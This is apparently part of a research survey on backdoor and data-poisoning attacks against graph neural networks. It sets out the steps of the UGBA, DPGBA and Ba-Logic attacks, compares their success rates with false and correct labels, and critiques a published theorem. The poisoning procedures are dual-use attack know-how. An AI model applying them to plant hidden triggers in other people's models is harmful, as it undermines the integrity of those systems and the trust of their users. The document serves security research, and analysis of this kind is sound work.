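Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, introduced GTA, which trains a generator to produce a different trigger for each input. GTA was designed for a different setting from the later experiments. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), it plants its backdoor in a pretrained model, and the backdoor should survive further training. For attacks on single nodes, *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) describes GTA's aim as misclassifying every node within $K$ steps of the trigger, where $K$ is the number of layers in the model. Later researchers use a simpler version that attaches triggers to random nodes and gives those nodes the target label.

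Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* that GTA needed many poisoned nodes on a large graph. Its triggers also differed so much from the nodes they were linked to that a defender could find and cut the links. Their own attack, UGBA, addresses both problems.

1. The attacker trains a GCN on the labelled nodes and uses it to predict the classes of the unlabelled ones.
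2. For each class except the target, the attacker groups the nodes predicted to be in it into clusters. From each cluster the attacker picks nodes that lie near the centre and have few links.
3. The attacker gives these nodes the target label.
4. A small neural network, the generator, takes a node's features and produces a trigger of up to three new nodes, including their features and the links among them.
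5. The attacker alternates between training a surrogate GCN on the poisoned graph and training the generator to make the surrogate assign the target class to any node with a trigger. A further term in the generator's loss keeps linked nodes similar.

DPGBA followed a year later. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) showed that the trigger nodes of both GTA and UGBA have feature values far outside the normal range. DPGBA therefore trains a detector to tell trigger nodes from real ones, and trains its trigger generator to fool the detector. A victim model learns such ordinary-looking triggers less easily, so DPGBA also trains the triggers to give all poisoned nodes similar vectors, close to those of real target-class nodes.

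### Whether UGBA changes labels

Meguro and colleagues class UGBA as a clean-label attack, but Zhang and colleagues list it among those that alter labels. The original paper, by Dai and colleagues, supports Zhang's classification. UGBA picks nodes that its GCN has placed in other classes, and its published algorithm then assigns them the target class. Dai and colleagues also refer to the "dirty labels" of poisoned nodes and describe the Xu-Picek attack, which keeps the labels, as a different approach.

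The disagreement may arise because the poisoned nodes had no labels beforehand. UGBA doesn't overwrite any labels, but nearly all the labels it adds are false. A clean-label attack poisons only examples that already carry the target label, so UGBA is a label-flipping attack. DPGBA labels unlabelled nodes in the same way.

Whether an attacker could add such labels depends on who labels the data. Dai and colleagues point out that when a social network looks for malicious users, many labels come from user reports, which an attacker can also submit. The case for clean-label attacks depends on the dataset being labelled by the owner's own experts.

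### Success before and after conversion

The table compares each attack's ASR with false labels and with correct ones. OGB-arxiv is a citation network of 169,343 papers in 40 classes. The victim model is a GCN, except in the DPGBA column, which averages over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT.

| Dataset | GTA | GTA-C | UGBA | UGBA-C | DPGBA | DPGBA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.9% | 32.45% | 98.8% | 68.32% | 96.7% | 59.55% |
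| Pubmed | 92.8% | 38.84% | 96.3% | 71.24% | 92.6% | 64.19% |
| Flickr | 99.9% | 48.12% | 96.9% | 66.49% | 96.4% | 69.66% |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.2% | 37.16% | 98.8% | 69.71% | 95.1% | 58.96% |

With correct labels, UGBA lost 25 to 30 percentage points, DPGBA lost 27 to 37 and GTA lost 38 to 66. The false-label figures for GTA and UGBA come from Dai and colleagues. Zhang and Dai reran both attacks and got averages between 88% and 98%, so the high starting figures for these two attacks are well supported.

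Those losses are much larger than the 9 to 15 points that Xing and colleagues found on Cora with a copied feature trigger. That trigger may have worked partly without poisoning, and a trigger that depends more on training should lose more when the training signal weakens.

UGBA-C and DPGBA-C still did better on every dataset than the Fan-Dai attack, which was designed for correct labels. With a GCN, the Fan-Dai attack's ASR was 34.77% on Cora and 25.56% on OGB-arxiv, about half that of UGBA-C or less. This may be partly because it uses only one trigger node. When Dai and colleagues limited UGBA to one trigger node on OGB-arxiv, its ASR with false labels was 83.0%, compared with 98.9% with two. A fourth converted attack, EBA-C, uses a random subgraph and an explanation tool to choose which nodes to poison. Its ASR with a GCN was between 29% and 32% on all four datasets.

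### Ten false labels against a hundred correct ones

In most cases the table understates the effect of the labels, because the converted attack poisoned more nodes than the original. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 100 nodes each on Cora and Pubmed and 200 each on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Dai and colleagues had poisoned 10, 40, 80 and 160 on the same datasets, in that order. The exception is DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, which poisoned 565 nodes before conversion.

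Zhang and colleagues also ran UGBA-C and DPGBA-C with 10 to 50 poisoned nodes, which allows a comparison at equal numbers.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | UGBA | UGBA-C | DPGBA | DPGBA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 98.8% | 15.29% | 96.7% | 17.87% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 96.3% | 64.07% | 92.6% | 55.57% |

On Cora, using correct labels lowered each attack's success rate by about 80 points. Ten papers with false labels helped the attacker more than a hundred with correct ones. This fits the earlier loss calculation, in which relabelled examples affected training more than correctly labelled ones.

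Poisoning more nodes soon brings little further gain. On Cora, the ASR of UGBA-C rose from 15% with 10 poisoned nodes to 62% with 30, but only to 63% with 50 and 68% with 100. On Pubmed, going from 100 to 300 nodes raised the ASR of UGBA-C from 71.1% to 71.5% and that of GTA-C from 38.4% to 38.7%, while DPGBA-C stayed at 64.2%. With false labels, GTA kept improving over a much wider range. Its ASR on OGB-arxiv with GraphSAGE rose from 62.4% with 240 poisoned nodes to 94.8% with 2,400.

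Graph size may explain some of this difference. On OGB-arxiv, most of the attacks that keep the labels correct also improved as the number of poisoned nodes rose from 80 to 480. On the two smaller graphs, though, a shortage of poisoned nodes can't be limiting the converted attacks.

This also limits the explanation from Yadong Wang and colleagues in the previous section, that the trigger fails because most target-class examples don't carry it. Zhang and colleagues hide half of each graph during training, which leaves 1,354 papers on Cora, or about 190 per class. If the target class is of average size, the 100 poisoned papers that carry the trigger are more than half of it. UGBA-C still failed on almost a third of the test nodes.

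Poisoning so much of one class also lowered the GCN's clean accuracy on Cora, by 3.3 to 3.9 points across the three converted attacks. UGBA with ten false labels had not lowered it at all. Keeping the labels correct therefore made the attacks less successful and their effect on the model more visible.

### What a trigger scores when it does nothing

The Xu-Picek attack had the lowest success rates in these experiments. With a GCN, its success rate was 18.22% on Cora, 22.18% on Pubmed, 0.00% on Flickr and 0.01% on OGB-arxiv.

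The first two figures look too high to be ordinary errors. A clean GCN misclassifies 16.2% of Cora's test nodes. If those errors were spread evenly over the six wrong classes, under 3% of the nodes outside the target class would be assigned to it. On Pubmed, where the error rate is 13.6% and there are two wrong classes, the share would be about 7%. The random subgraph therefore seems to have planted a weak backdoor on both datasets.

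Dai and colleagues tested SBA, an older label-flipping attack with a random trigger, after removing links between dissimilar nodes, which disconnects many of the triggers. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 17.1% on Cora, 22.4% on Pubmed, zero on Flickr and 0.1% on OGB-arxiv. The Xu-Picek attack, which uses a random subgraph as its trigger, differed from these rates by at most about one percentage point when run with correct labels. It therefore did no better than a random trigger that a defender had largely disconnected.

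The likely reason is that both groups count nodes that already belong to the target class. Both attack a random sample of the hidden nodes, and neither mentions leaving those nodes out. The model puts most of them in the target class anyway, and each one then counts as a success. Both groups use class 0 as the target, so the ASR of a useless trigger would depend on how often the model predicts class 0. That could well be a fifth of the time on Pubmed and almost never on OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes.

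If this is right, GTA-C on Cora did only about 15 points better than a trigger that does nothing, and UGBA-C did about 50 points better. The relative gap between results with false labels and results with correct labels is then larger than in the raw rates.

With ten poisoned nodes on Pubmed, EBA-C had an ASR of 0.69% and UGBA-C had one of 11.89%, both below the roughly 22% expected from a trigger that has no effect. Either Zhang and colleagues counted differently in the runs with few poisoned nodes, or these triggers pushed nodes away from the target class. This makes the comparison at equal numbers of poisoned nodes less certain, though the 80-point gap is too large for counting alone to explain.

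### A control without poison

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a no-poison control for DPGBA in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*. They removed the triggers from the training data, trained a GCN on what remained and then attached triggers to test nodes. The clean model assigned 34.72% of these nodes to the target class on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, compared with the 14.29% and 2.5% they give for guessing among equally likely classes.

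On Cora, the trigger therefore works partly as an ordinary adversarial change, which is unsurprising because DPGBA trains its triggers to make a node's vector resemble those of the target class. Poisoning with false labels raised the ASR on Cora by about 62 points over this control. If DPGBA-C's triggers have the same effect on a clean model, poisoning with correct labels added only about 25 points. On OGB-arxiv, the same subtraction gives about 90 points with false labels and 54 with correct ones.

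These are estimates, because nobody has run the control on the converted attack. That attack's generator trains on different poisoned nodes, so its triggers may work better or worse on a clean model.

### How fair the conversions were

Zhang and colleagues ran the conversions to show the need for their own attack, Ba-Logic, so they had little reason to make the rival attacks perform well, though they report tuning every method on validation data. One of them, Enyan Dai, also co-wrote the UGBA and DPGBA papers, so those two conversions benefited from someone who knew the originals, while GTA, which lost the most when converted, had no such advantage.

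The size of that loss is puzzling. With false labels, GTA and UGBA both reached about 99% on Cora. With correct labels, they were 36 points apart, even though both use trained generators and the same number of trigger nodes. UGBA also has a similarity constraint and chooses nodes carefully, but the constraint mainly hides the trigger. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the gap, and one possibility is that they adapted GTA poorly.

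The conversion changed the labelling rule and also gave the attacker far fewer nodes to choose from. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, about 1,900 of Cora's papers (70% of its nodes) were unlabelled but available for training, while an average class had only 39 labelled papers. UGBA also relies on clustering to find typical members of every class except the target, and a clean-label attacker can't poison those. Applied to the target class, the same rule would favour its most typical members, which change the model least. Zhang and colleagues say that they took the poisoned nodes from the target class and kept all other settings, but they don't explain how they handled the clustering.

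The selection test described earlier measured how much the choice of nodes mattered by having other attacks select uncertain nodes, as Ba-Logic does. Averaged over three victim models, DPGBA-C's ASR rose by 2 to 10 points, reaching 68% to 71%. UGBA-C gained less than one point on Cora and Pubmed. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, its reported ASR and clean accuracy match the averages from the original runs to two decimal places, so these may be the old results.

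Even with better nodes, neither attack averaged more than 72% on any dataset. The choice of nodes therefore explains only part of the loss, and most of the rest probably comes from the triggers. The attackers trained these triggers to work with false labels, which force the model to learn the triggers. Ba-Logic, whose triggers are trained for correct labels, exceeded 94% on all four datasets with the same number of poisoned nodes. The results for the converted attacks show how poorly older designs work with correct labels, but they aren't an upper limit for clean-label attacks.

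### How much the model relies on the trigger

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the poisoned node's real neighbours, which already indicate its label, so the model can predict it without relying on the trigger. They measure this reliance with the importance rate of triggers. For each poisoned node, GNNExplainer ranks the surrounding nodes by how much they matter to the prediction, and the importance rate is the share of the top $k$ nodes that belong to the trigger.

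The table gives the average rates on Cora, next to each attack's ASR with a GCN.

| Attack | Importance rate, top 3 | Importance rate, top 5 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu-Picek | 12.3% | 15.1% | 18.22% |
| GTA-C | 21.0% | 22.6% | 32.45% |
| DPGBA-C | 33.8% | 34.7% | 59.55% |
| UGBA-C | 42.4% | 44.3% | 68.32% |

The attacks rank in the same order in every column. Zhang and colleagues describe all the rates as low, but they don't say what rate to expect from nodes picked at random. A Cora paper has about four links. If each of its neighbours also has four, a two-layer GCN draws on 17 papers: the paper itself, its four neighbours and their 12 other neighbours. Adding three trigger nodes makes 20, so a node picked at random would be a trigger node about 15% of the time.

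By this standard, the model treated the Xu-Picek trigger much like any other nearby nodes, which is consistent with the trigger's failure to beat a disconnected one. UGBA-C's trigger nodes appeared nearly three times as often as expected by chance, so the model had learned to use them, but not enough to override the real neighbours every time.

The importance rate describes the failure better than it explains it. A trigger that the model relies on can, almost by definition, change its predictions, so some agreement between the rate and the ASR is expected. Zhang and colleagues also measure the rate on poisoned training nodes, where the real neighbours and the trigger support the same class, whereas at test time they support different classes. A trigger could rank low during training because it is redundant and still determine the prediction at test time.

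### A theorem about importance and success

To show that a low importance rate leads to a weak attack, Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem. It puts an upper limit on the probability that the model assigns a node with a trigger to the target class:

$$P\big(f(v_i)=y_t\big) \;\le\; 2d\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\deg_i\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\lVert \mu_{y_t}-\mu_{y_i}\rVert_2^2}{2\,d\,S^2}\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

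- $v_i$ is the node with the trigger, $y_i$ its true class, $f(v_i)$ the model's prediction and $y_t$ the target class.
- $d$ is the number of features per node, and $\deg_i$ is the number of neighbours of $v_i$.
- $\gamma$ is the importance rate, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
- $\mu_{y_i}$ and $\mu_{y_t}$ are the average feature vectors of the two classes.
- $S$ is the largest absolute value that a feature can take.

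The theorem assumes that a node's features follow a distribution set by its class and that the features are independent of one another. The limit falls as the node gets more neighbours or as the classes move further apart, and it rises with $\gamma$.

A limit on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. Suppose there are 500 features, as on Pubmed, and none can be negative. The two classes are furthest apart when every feature is always 0 in one class and always $S$ in the other, which makes the squared distance $dS^2$. With $\gamma = 0$, the limit becomes

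$$1000\,e^{-\deg_i/2}$$

This limit falls below 1 when $\deg_i$ exceeds $2\ln 1000$, or about 13.8. At 14 neighbours it is 0.91. At four neighbours, close to the average on Pubmed, it is 135, which places no constraint on the probability.

Less favourable values raise the threshold quickly. If the squared distance between the classes is a tenth of the maximum, the node needs 139 neighbours. On Cora, with 1,433 features and the maximum separation, the threshold is 16 neighbours for $\gamma = 0$ and 48 for UGBA-C's rate of 0.424. Real classes share much of their vocabulary and are much closer together than that, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a typical node in either dataset.

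Even a useful upper limit could only show that an attack must fail. If a higher importance rate raised the limit from 0.2 to 0.6, the actual probability of success could stay at 0.1. The theorem can't show that making a trigger more important makes it more successful, and only experiments support that claim.

### Gaps in the proof

The published proof has several problems. The most serious is that, partway through, Zhang and colleagues replace the importance rate $\gamma$ with the share of a node's neighbours that are trigger nodes. A node with four real neighbours and one linked trigger node has a share of 0.2 before any training. Because this share does not depend on what the model has learned, the result concerns the number of attached trigger nodes, not how much the model relies on them.

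The proof also assumes that the trigger nodes' features average out to those of the target class. Zhang and Dai found that the trigger nodes of GTA and UGBA instead lie far from all the clean data, so the theorem doesn't cover two of the three triggers it is meant to explain.

The proof also defines success too strictly. Its model assigns a node to the class with the nearest average, so a trigger succeeds once it moves the node's vector past the halfway point between the two averages. Zhang and colleagues require the vector to come within a small distance of the target-class average, and then leave that distance out of the final formula. Correcting this replaces $(1-\gamma)$ with $(\tfrac12-\gamma)$ for values of $\gamma$ below one half. With the rest of the formula unchanged, the threshold in the first example rises from 14 neighbours to 56.

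The theorem is false when trigger nodes make up more than half of a node's neighbours. In the earlier example of two fully separated classes, if trigger nodes with target-class features make up 60% of a node's 200 neighbours, the neighbours' average lies 60% of the way towards the target class, so the model always predicts that class. The theorem limits the probability of that prediction to about 0.0001. The error doesn't conflict with any of the experiments, because a three-node trigger can exceed half only on a node with one or two real neighbours, where the theorem's limit is far above 1.

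The last step contains another mistake. The model multiplies all features by a weight matrix, which may shrink the difference between the two classes. Zhang and colleagues replace this difference with its largest possible value. Because the difference appears in a negative exponent, a larger value makes the limit smaller, and the inequality no longer follows. Repairing this step would bring the weight matrix back into the formula, so the limit would depend on what the model had learned.

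## Training triggers to outweigh real neighbours, 2026

Ba-Logic is a procedure for training triggers, and the evidence for it comes from experiments, not from that theorem. Zhang and colleagues designed it to fix the weakness they saw in the converted attacks. The attacker first picks target-class nodes that a clean model classifies with little confidence, then trains a generator to produce triggers that influence the prediction more than a node's real neighbours do.

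Ba-Logic picks uncertain examples, as Xia and colleagues had already done with nodes and *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* had done with whole graphs. Its new part is how it trains the trigger.

### Scoring the nodes

The attacker trains a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and gives each labelled node of the target class a score:

$$U(v) = \big(1 - p_t(v)\big) - \sum_{j} p_j(v) \ln p_j(v)$$

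Here $p_j$ is the probability the GCN gives to class $j$, and $t$ is the target class. The part in brackets is large when the model gives the target class a low probability. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the probabilities. It is zero when the model puts all the probability on one class and largest when it spreads it evenly. The attacker poisons the nodes with the highest scores.

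The table works out the score for four made-up nodes in a task with three classes.

| Probabilities (target class first) | $1 - p_t$ | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 1.69 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.34 |
| 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 1.86 |

The first node is typical of its class and has the lowest score. The model barely classifies the second correctly, and this node scores higher than the third, which the model confidently misclassifies. The model also misclassifies the fourth, which has almost the highest score possible with three classes.

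The balance between the two parts depends on the number of classes. The entropy can't exceed the logarithm of that number, which is 1.10 for Pubmed's three classes and 3.69 for OGB-arxiv's 40, while $1 - p_t$ can't exceed 1. On OGB-arxiv the rule therefore selects mostly for a spread-out prediction, whatever the probability of the target class.

Ba-Logic probably poisons many nodes that the rule of Meguro and colleagues would forbid, because it gives the highest scores to misclassified nodes. On Pubmed, the half of the graph used for training has an average of about 3,300 nodes per class. If all of them have labels and the GCN misclassifies them as often as it does test nodes, it misclassifies about 450 nodes in the target class, while the attacker poisons only 100. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of their poisoned nodes the GCN had classified correctly.

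### A trigger generated for each node

The trigger generator is a two-layer neural network that takes a node's features and produces the features of three new nodes, along with the links among them. On Cora, this means 4,299 feature values and three possible links. A link either exists or doesn't, so training can't adjust it gradually. The generator therefore uses a technique from binarized neural networks that rounds a value to 0 or 1 when computing the prediction but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient.

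The generator's output depends on a node's features, so every node gets its own trigger. The attacker keeps the generator after the poisoning and uses it at test time to produce triggers for the nodes under attack.

### Importance as sensitivity

To train triggers to be important, the attacker needs a measure of importance that is quick to compute. GNNExplainer isn't suitable because it runs a separate optimisation for every explanation, which takes time and makes it hard to pass gradients back to the generator. Zhang and colleagues instead use the size of a gradient. If $\tilde y_t$ is the target-class score of a node with a trigger, the importance of any nearby node $j$ with features $x_j$ is

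$$S_j = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \tilde y_t}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert_2$$

This measures how strongly the score would respond to a small change in node $j$'s features, not how much those features currently contribute to the score. Suppose the score is $6a + 2b$, where $a$ is a feature of a trigger node and $b$ is a feature of a real neighbour. The trigger node has an importance of 6 and the neighbour has an importance of 2. But if $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 1, the trigger node adds 0.6 to the score and the neighbour adds 2.

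Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether $\tilde y_t$ is the raw score or the probability after the softmax, and this affects what the generator can learn. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs is linear over small regions, so a small change to the trigger's features usually leaves the gradient of a raw score unchanged. If $\tilde y_t$ is the raw score, training for importance would therefore act mainly on the trigger's links, which affect how much weight the GCN gives each node. If it is the probability, the features matter as well, but the rest of the training pushes the probability towards 1, and every gradient shrinks towards zero as it gets closer.

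After training, the triggers were also scored with GNNExplainer, which measures importance differently. Ba-Logic's triggers mostly scored close to the maximum, whereas those of UGBA-C and DPGBA-C mostly scored low. Although the gradient is a rough measure, training with it produced triggers that also scored as important under a separate method.

### A margin in place of a maximum

The obvious approach would be to make the trigger's importance as large as possible. A gradient has no upper limit, though, so the generator could always lower its loss by increasing the importance further. Zhang and colleagues say that this can lead to infinitely large gradients and severely damage the model's normal accuracy. They ask only that the trigger nodes' total importance exceed that of the real nodes around them by a margin $T$:

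$$L_A = \sum_{i} \max\Big(0,\; T - \Big(\sum_{g \in \text{trigger}} S_g - \sum_{c \in \text{real nodes}} S_c\Big)\Big)$$

The outer sum covers every node $i$ to which the attacker attaches a trigger during training. On Cora, $T$ is 32. The example below shows the loss for a single node, using made-up importance values.

| Trigger nodes, total | Real nodes, total | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
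| 12 | 20 | −8 | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

In the last row, the trigger has passed the margin, so the loss is zero and does not train the generator to raise the importance further.

Because the formula compares totals, three trigger nodes have to outweigh all the real nodes that affect the prediction, however many there are. Well-connected graphs therefore need a larger margin. The margin $T$, chosen on validation data, is 32 for Cora and Pubmed, 64 for Flickr and 72 for OGB-arxiv. A paper in OGB-arxiv has about 14 links on average, compared with four or five in Cora and Pubmed. Too large a margin makes the generator harder to train, which lowers the ASR.

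### Keeping the trigger similar to its node

A further term in the generator's loss makes the trigger harder to notice. It uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors. For every link inside the trigger, and every link between the trigger and the node it is attached to, the loss includes

$$\exp\big(-\mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k)\big)$$

This penalty is 0.37 for two nodes whose features point in the same direction and 1 for two nodes with no features in common. Because it isn't a strict limit, the generator can reduce similarity if doing so improves the other terms enough.

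The idea for the penalty comes from UGBA. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so doubling every feature value of a trigger node leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty alone therefore wouldn't prevent the out-of-range feature values that Zhang and Dai found in UGBA's triggers. Zhang and colleagues say that other constraints could replace the penalty.

### Alternating between surrogate and generator

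The attacker has to train the trigger for a model that will itself train on the trigger. This makes the task a two-level optimisation, in which the generator's best settings depend on a surrogate whose training depends on the generator. The generator minimises

$$\sum_{v} \ell\big(f(\tilde v),\, t\big) + L_U + \beta L_A$$

where $\tilde v$ is node $v$ with its trigger, $f$ the surrogate, $\ell$ the cross-entropy, $L_U$ the similarity penalty and $\beta$ the weight of the importance loss. The first sum covers all the available nodes and not just the poisoned ones, because the trigger has to work on nodes of every class at test time.

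1. The attacker selects the nodes to poison with the score $U$ and sets up a new surrogate GCN and a generator.
2. The attacker attaches the generator's current triggers to the selected nodes and trains the surrogate for a few steps on the resulting graph, with all labels correct.
3. The attacker then holds the surrogate fixed and updates the generator to lower its loss.
4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps, for 200 rounds in the experiments.
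5. Finally, the attacker attaches the finished triggers to the selected nodes. The victim trains on this graph in the ordinary way.

The importance loss affects only the generator. The surrogate, like the later victim, trains only to predict the correct labels. The attacker can't make the victim rely on the trigger, so they look for triggers that a normally trained model comes to rely on.

The Xia attack uses a surrogate trained once on clean data. Ba-Logic's surrogate keeps training on the poisoned nodes, which makes it a better stand-in for the victim. In the third step, a full calculation would include how a change in the trigger alters the surrogate's later training. Ba-Logic leaves this out to save time, so each update only improves the trigger against the current surrogate, as one would when constructing an ordinary adversarial change. The attack accounts for the effect of poisoning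 only because the surrogate trains again in the next round.

On an A100 graphics processor, the whole procedure took 123 seconds on Flickr and 156 seconds on OGB-arxiv, a little over twice as long as DPGBA.

### Results with a GCN victim

Zhang and colleagues hid half of each graph's nodes while preparing the attack. They attached triggers to half of the hidden nodes to measure the ASR and used the other half to measure clean accuracy. The surrogate was always a two-layer GCN. Each figure is an average over five runs. For the same number of poisoned nodes, the last column gives the best converted attack, which is DPGBA-C on Flickr and UGBA-C on the other datasets.

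| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after Ba-Logic | ASR, Ba-Logic | ASR, best converted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.78% | 83.59% | 98.52% | 68.32% |
| Pubmed | 86.38% | 86.03% | 96.75% | 71.24% |
| Flickr | 46.21% | 46.05% | 99.98% | 69.66% |
| OGB-arxiv | 66.58% | 65.82% | 98.04% | 69.71% |

Ba-Logic scored 26 to 30 points higher than the best converted attack. On Cora, about 677 nodes received a trigger in each run, and the model assigned all but about ten of them to the target class.

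The results on Flickr and OGB-arxiv are the most convincing, because a trigger that does nothing scores almost zero there, compared with perhaps 20% on Cora and Pubmed.

Ba-Logic lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on every dataset. On Cora, the converted attacks had lowered the GCN's clean accuracy by more than three points with the same number of poisoned nodes. Ba-Logic's small drop may be partly luck, because in a separate series with only 50 poisoned nodes, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points on Cora and 1.3 on Pubmed, more than it did with 100.

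The same series shows how many nodes the attack needs.

| Poisoned nodes | Cora, Ba-Logic | Cora, UGBA-C | Pubmed, Ba-Logic | Pubmed, UGBA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.16% | 15.29% | 62.07% | 11.89% |
| 20 | 87.13% | 51.26% | 88.04% | 34.62% |
| 30 | 92.17% | 62.20% | 94.79% | 64.16% |
| 50 | 96.05% | 63.23% | 95.71% | 63.97% |
| 100 | 98.52% | 68.32% | 96.75% | 71.24% |

On Cora, Ba-Logic needed about 100 poisoned nodes to match UGBA's result with ten falsely labelled ones. On Pubmed, Ba-Logic's ASR with 40 correctly labelled nodes was almost the same as UGBA's with 40 falsely labelled ones. Correct labels therefore still weaken the attack when the attacker can poison very few nodes, but with a few dozen nodes a better trigger makes up for most of the loss.

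Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the strongest earlier clean-label attack, the Xia attack, for their comparison. It had reached 97% to 99% with a GCN, though on training sets that probably favoured it.

### Separating selection from the importance loss

Zhang and colleagues tested three reduced versions of Ba-Logic on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. One picked the poisoned nodes at random, one trained the generator without the importance loss, and one did both. Random selection lowered the ASR less than removing the importance loss did. Removing the loss caused a large drop whether the nodes were picked at random or by Ba-Logic's selection rule.

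The version with random selection may have had an extra disadvantage. The paper describes it as picking nodes from the training graph, not just from the target class. If the experiment followed that description literally, most of the triggers went to nodes labelled with other classes and taught the model the wrong association. The test would then exaggerate the benefit of choosing uncertain nodes.

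The table compares Ba-Logic with rival attacks that borrowed its selection rule. Each ASR is an average over GCN, GAT and GIN victims.

| Dataset | Fan-Dai, own selection | Fan-Dai, borrowed rule | DPGBA-C, borrowed rule | UGBA-C, borrowed rule | Ba-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 34.84% | 56.84% | 67.87% | 68.94% | 98.20% |
| Pubmed | 40.71% | 58.38% | 70.31% | 68.87% | 96.89% |
| Flickr | 40.74% | 62.08% | 71.39% | 68.08% | 99.90% |
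| OGB-arxiv | 26.10% | 54.94% | 69.10% | 70.79% | 98.03% |

The Fan-Dai attack gained the most, but every attack remained at least 26 points below Ba-Logic. If the figures are right, they suggest that uncertain nodes are less effective than relabelled ones, since DPGBA-C stayed far below the rates DPGBA reached with false labels.

However, some of the other attacks' results in this test may also be old ones, not just UGBA-C's. In 22 of the 24 results for rival attacks, the clean accuracy equals the average from the original runs to two decimal places. Training on different poisoned nodes would almost certainly have changed it slightly, so it's unclear which attacks Zhang and colleagues reran. Their main results contain a similar oddity on Flickr, where the Fan-Dai attack and EBA-C have identical clean accuracies for all three victim models.

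A comparison with UGBA-C supports the importance loss independently of this test. Like Ba-Logic, UGBA trains a generator against a surrogate and penalises dissimilar features, so UGBA-C is close to Ba-Logic without the importance loss and the selection rule. UGBA-C averaged 68% to 71% in the original runs, 27 to 32 points below Ba-Logic. That gap reflects the two missing parts and differences in tuning. The importance loss probably accounts for most of it, since removing the loss did more damage than switching to random selection.

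Another experiment suggests that the exact choice of nodes matters less. Zhang and colleagues hid some of the training labels, or changed them at random, and ran the selection again. The more labels they hid or changed, the fewer of the original nodes the rule selected. Clean accuracy dropped considerably, but the ASR fell much less.

### Methods adapted from video

The importance loss has a much smaller advantage on whole graphs. Zhang and colleagues compared a version of Ba-Logic for graph classification with two methods they adapted from clean-label attacks on video. Both methods weaken the ordinary features of the poisoned examples without training for importance.

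One method, by Zhao and colleagues, combines a trained trigger with adversarial noise. In the graph version, the trigger replaces the features of nodes that GNNExplainer rates as unimportant. The other, by Guo, Tondi and Barni, poisons target-class examples that a surrogate model misclassifies. Its trigger was originally a change in colour over time, but the graph version adds a wave pattern to the features of the least important 30% of nodes. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), using the better of two versions of Zhao's method.

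| Dataset | Guo method | Zhao method | Ba-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 88.45% | 90.15% | 92.17% |
| PROTEINS | 71.96% | 86.43% | 89.67% |
| NCI1 | 83.71% | 95.17% | 94.38% |

Zhao's method came within about three points of Ba-Logic on MUTAG and PROTEINS and slightly beat it on NCI1, though it lowered clean accuracy by two to three points more. The same idea had backfired on graphs when Yadong Wang and colleagues combined it with a random subgraph, but it seems to work with a trained trigger, as it had on video. An attack can therefore get a high ASR with correct labels without training for importance, at least on whole graphs.

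The models in this comparison were weak. On MUTAG, the poisoned models had clean accuracies of 59% to 61%, below the 66% that always guessing the larger class would achieve. An ASR of about 90% on such a model may include many errors unrelated to the trigger. The paper also reports inconsistent clean accuracies for Ba-Logic on NCI1, with 80.39% in this comparison and 62.08% in another graph classification test, while the MUTAG and PROTEINS figures are the same in both.

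### How much of the success needs poisoning

Zhang and colleagues do not report a no-poison control for Ba-Logic. This omission matters because the triggers may also work on a model trained without the poison. The generator is trained to make the surrogate assign the target class to every node with a trigger, and the surrogate, trained only on correct labels, should behave much like a clean model on ordinary nodes. In the control for DPGBA, a clean GCN on Cora assigned about 35% of triggered nodes to the target class.

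The results with few poisoned nodes narrow the range. Increasing the number of poisoned nodes from 10 to 100 raised the ASR from 65% to 99% on Cora and from 62% to 97% on Pubmed. If the triggers are about equally strong at each number of nodes, poisoning accounts for the attack's success on at least a third of the test nodes. The share is probably a good deal larger, because going from 10 to 20 nodes alone added 22 points on Cora and 26 on Pubmed. Given such a steep rise, the ASR is unlikely to start near 60% with no poisoned nodes, but it could start at 20% or 40%.

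Every Ba-Logic figure above comes from its own authors. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a new defence mainly on label-flipping attacks, including GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. They write that they did not reproduce any recent clean-label attacks because none had public code. They may not have meant Ba-Logic, whose paper links to an anonymous code repository.

*Trojaning the Alignment* (2026) presents STAG, a later clean-label attack on graph foundation models, which developers train on many graphs and then adapt to particular tasks. On Cora and CiteSeer, STAG's ASR was already high when the attacker poisoned 10% of the available nodes, and it rose further with more poisoned nodes or with larger triggers of up to 15 nodes. Because these models differ so much from a two-layer GCN, the results neither confirm nor contradict those for Ba-Logic.

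## Whether an attack carries over to other architectures and datasets

The Ba-Logic results so far come from a GCN victim, and the attacker designed the triggers on a GCN too. A real attacker may not know the victim's architecture and may want to attack other kinds of graph. Papers use the word "transfer" for several different tests of this:

- An attacker designs a trigger on one architecture and uses it against a victim with another.
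- Researchers run the whole method again on a new dataset, with a new surrogate and new triggers.
- An attacker takes a finished trigger from one dataset and uses it on another.

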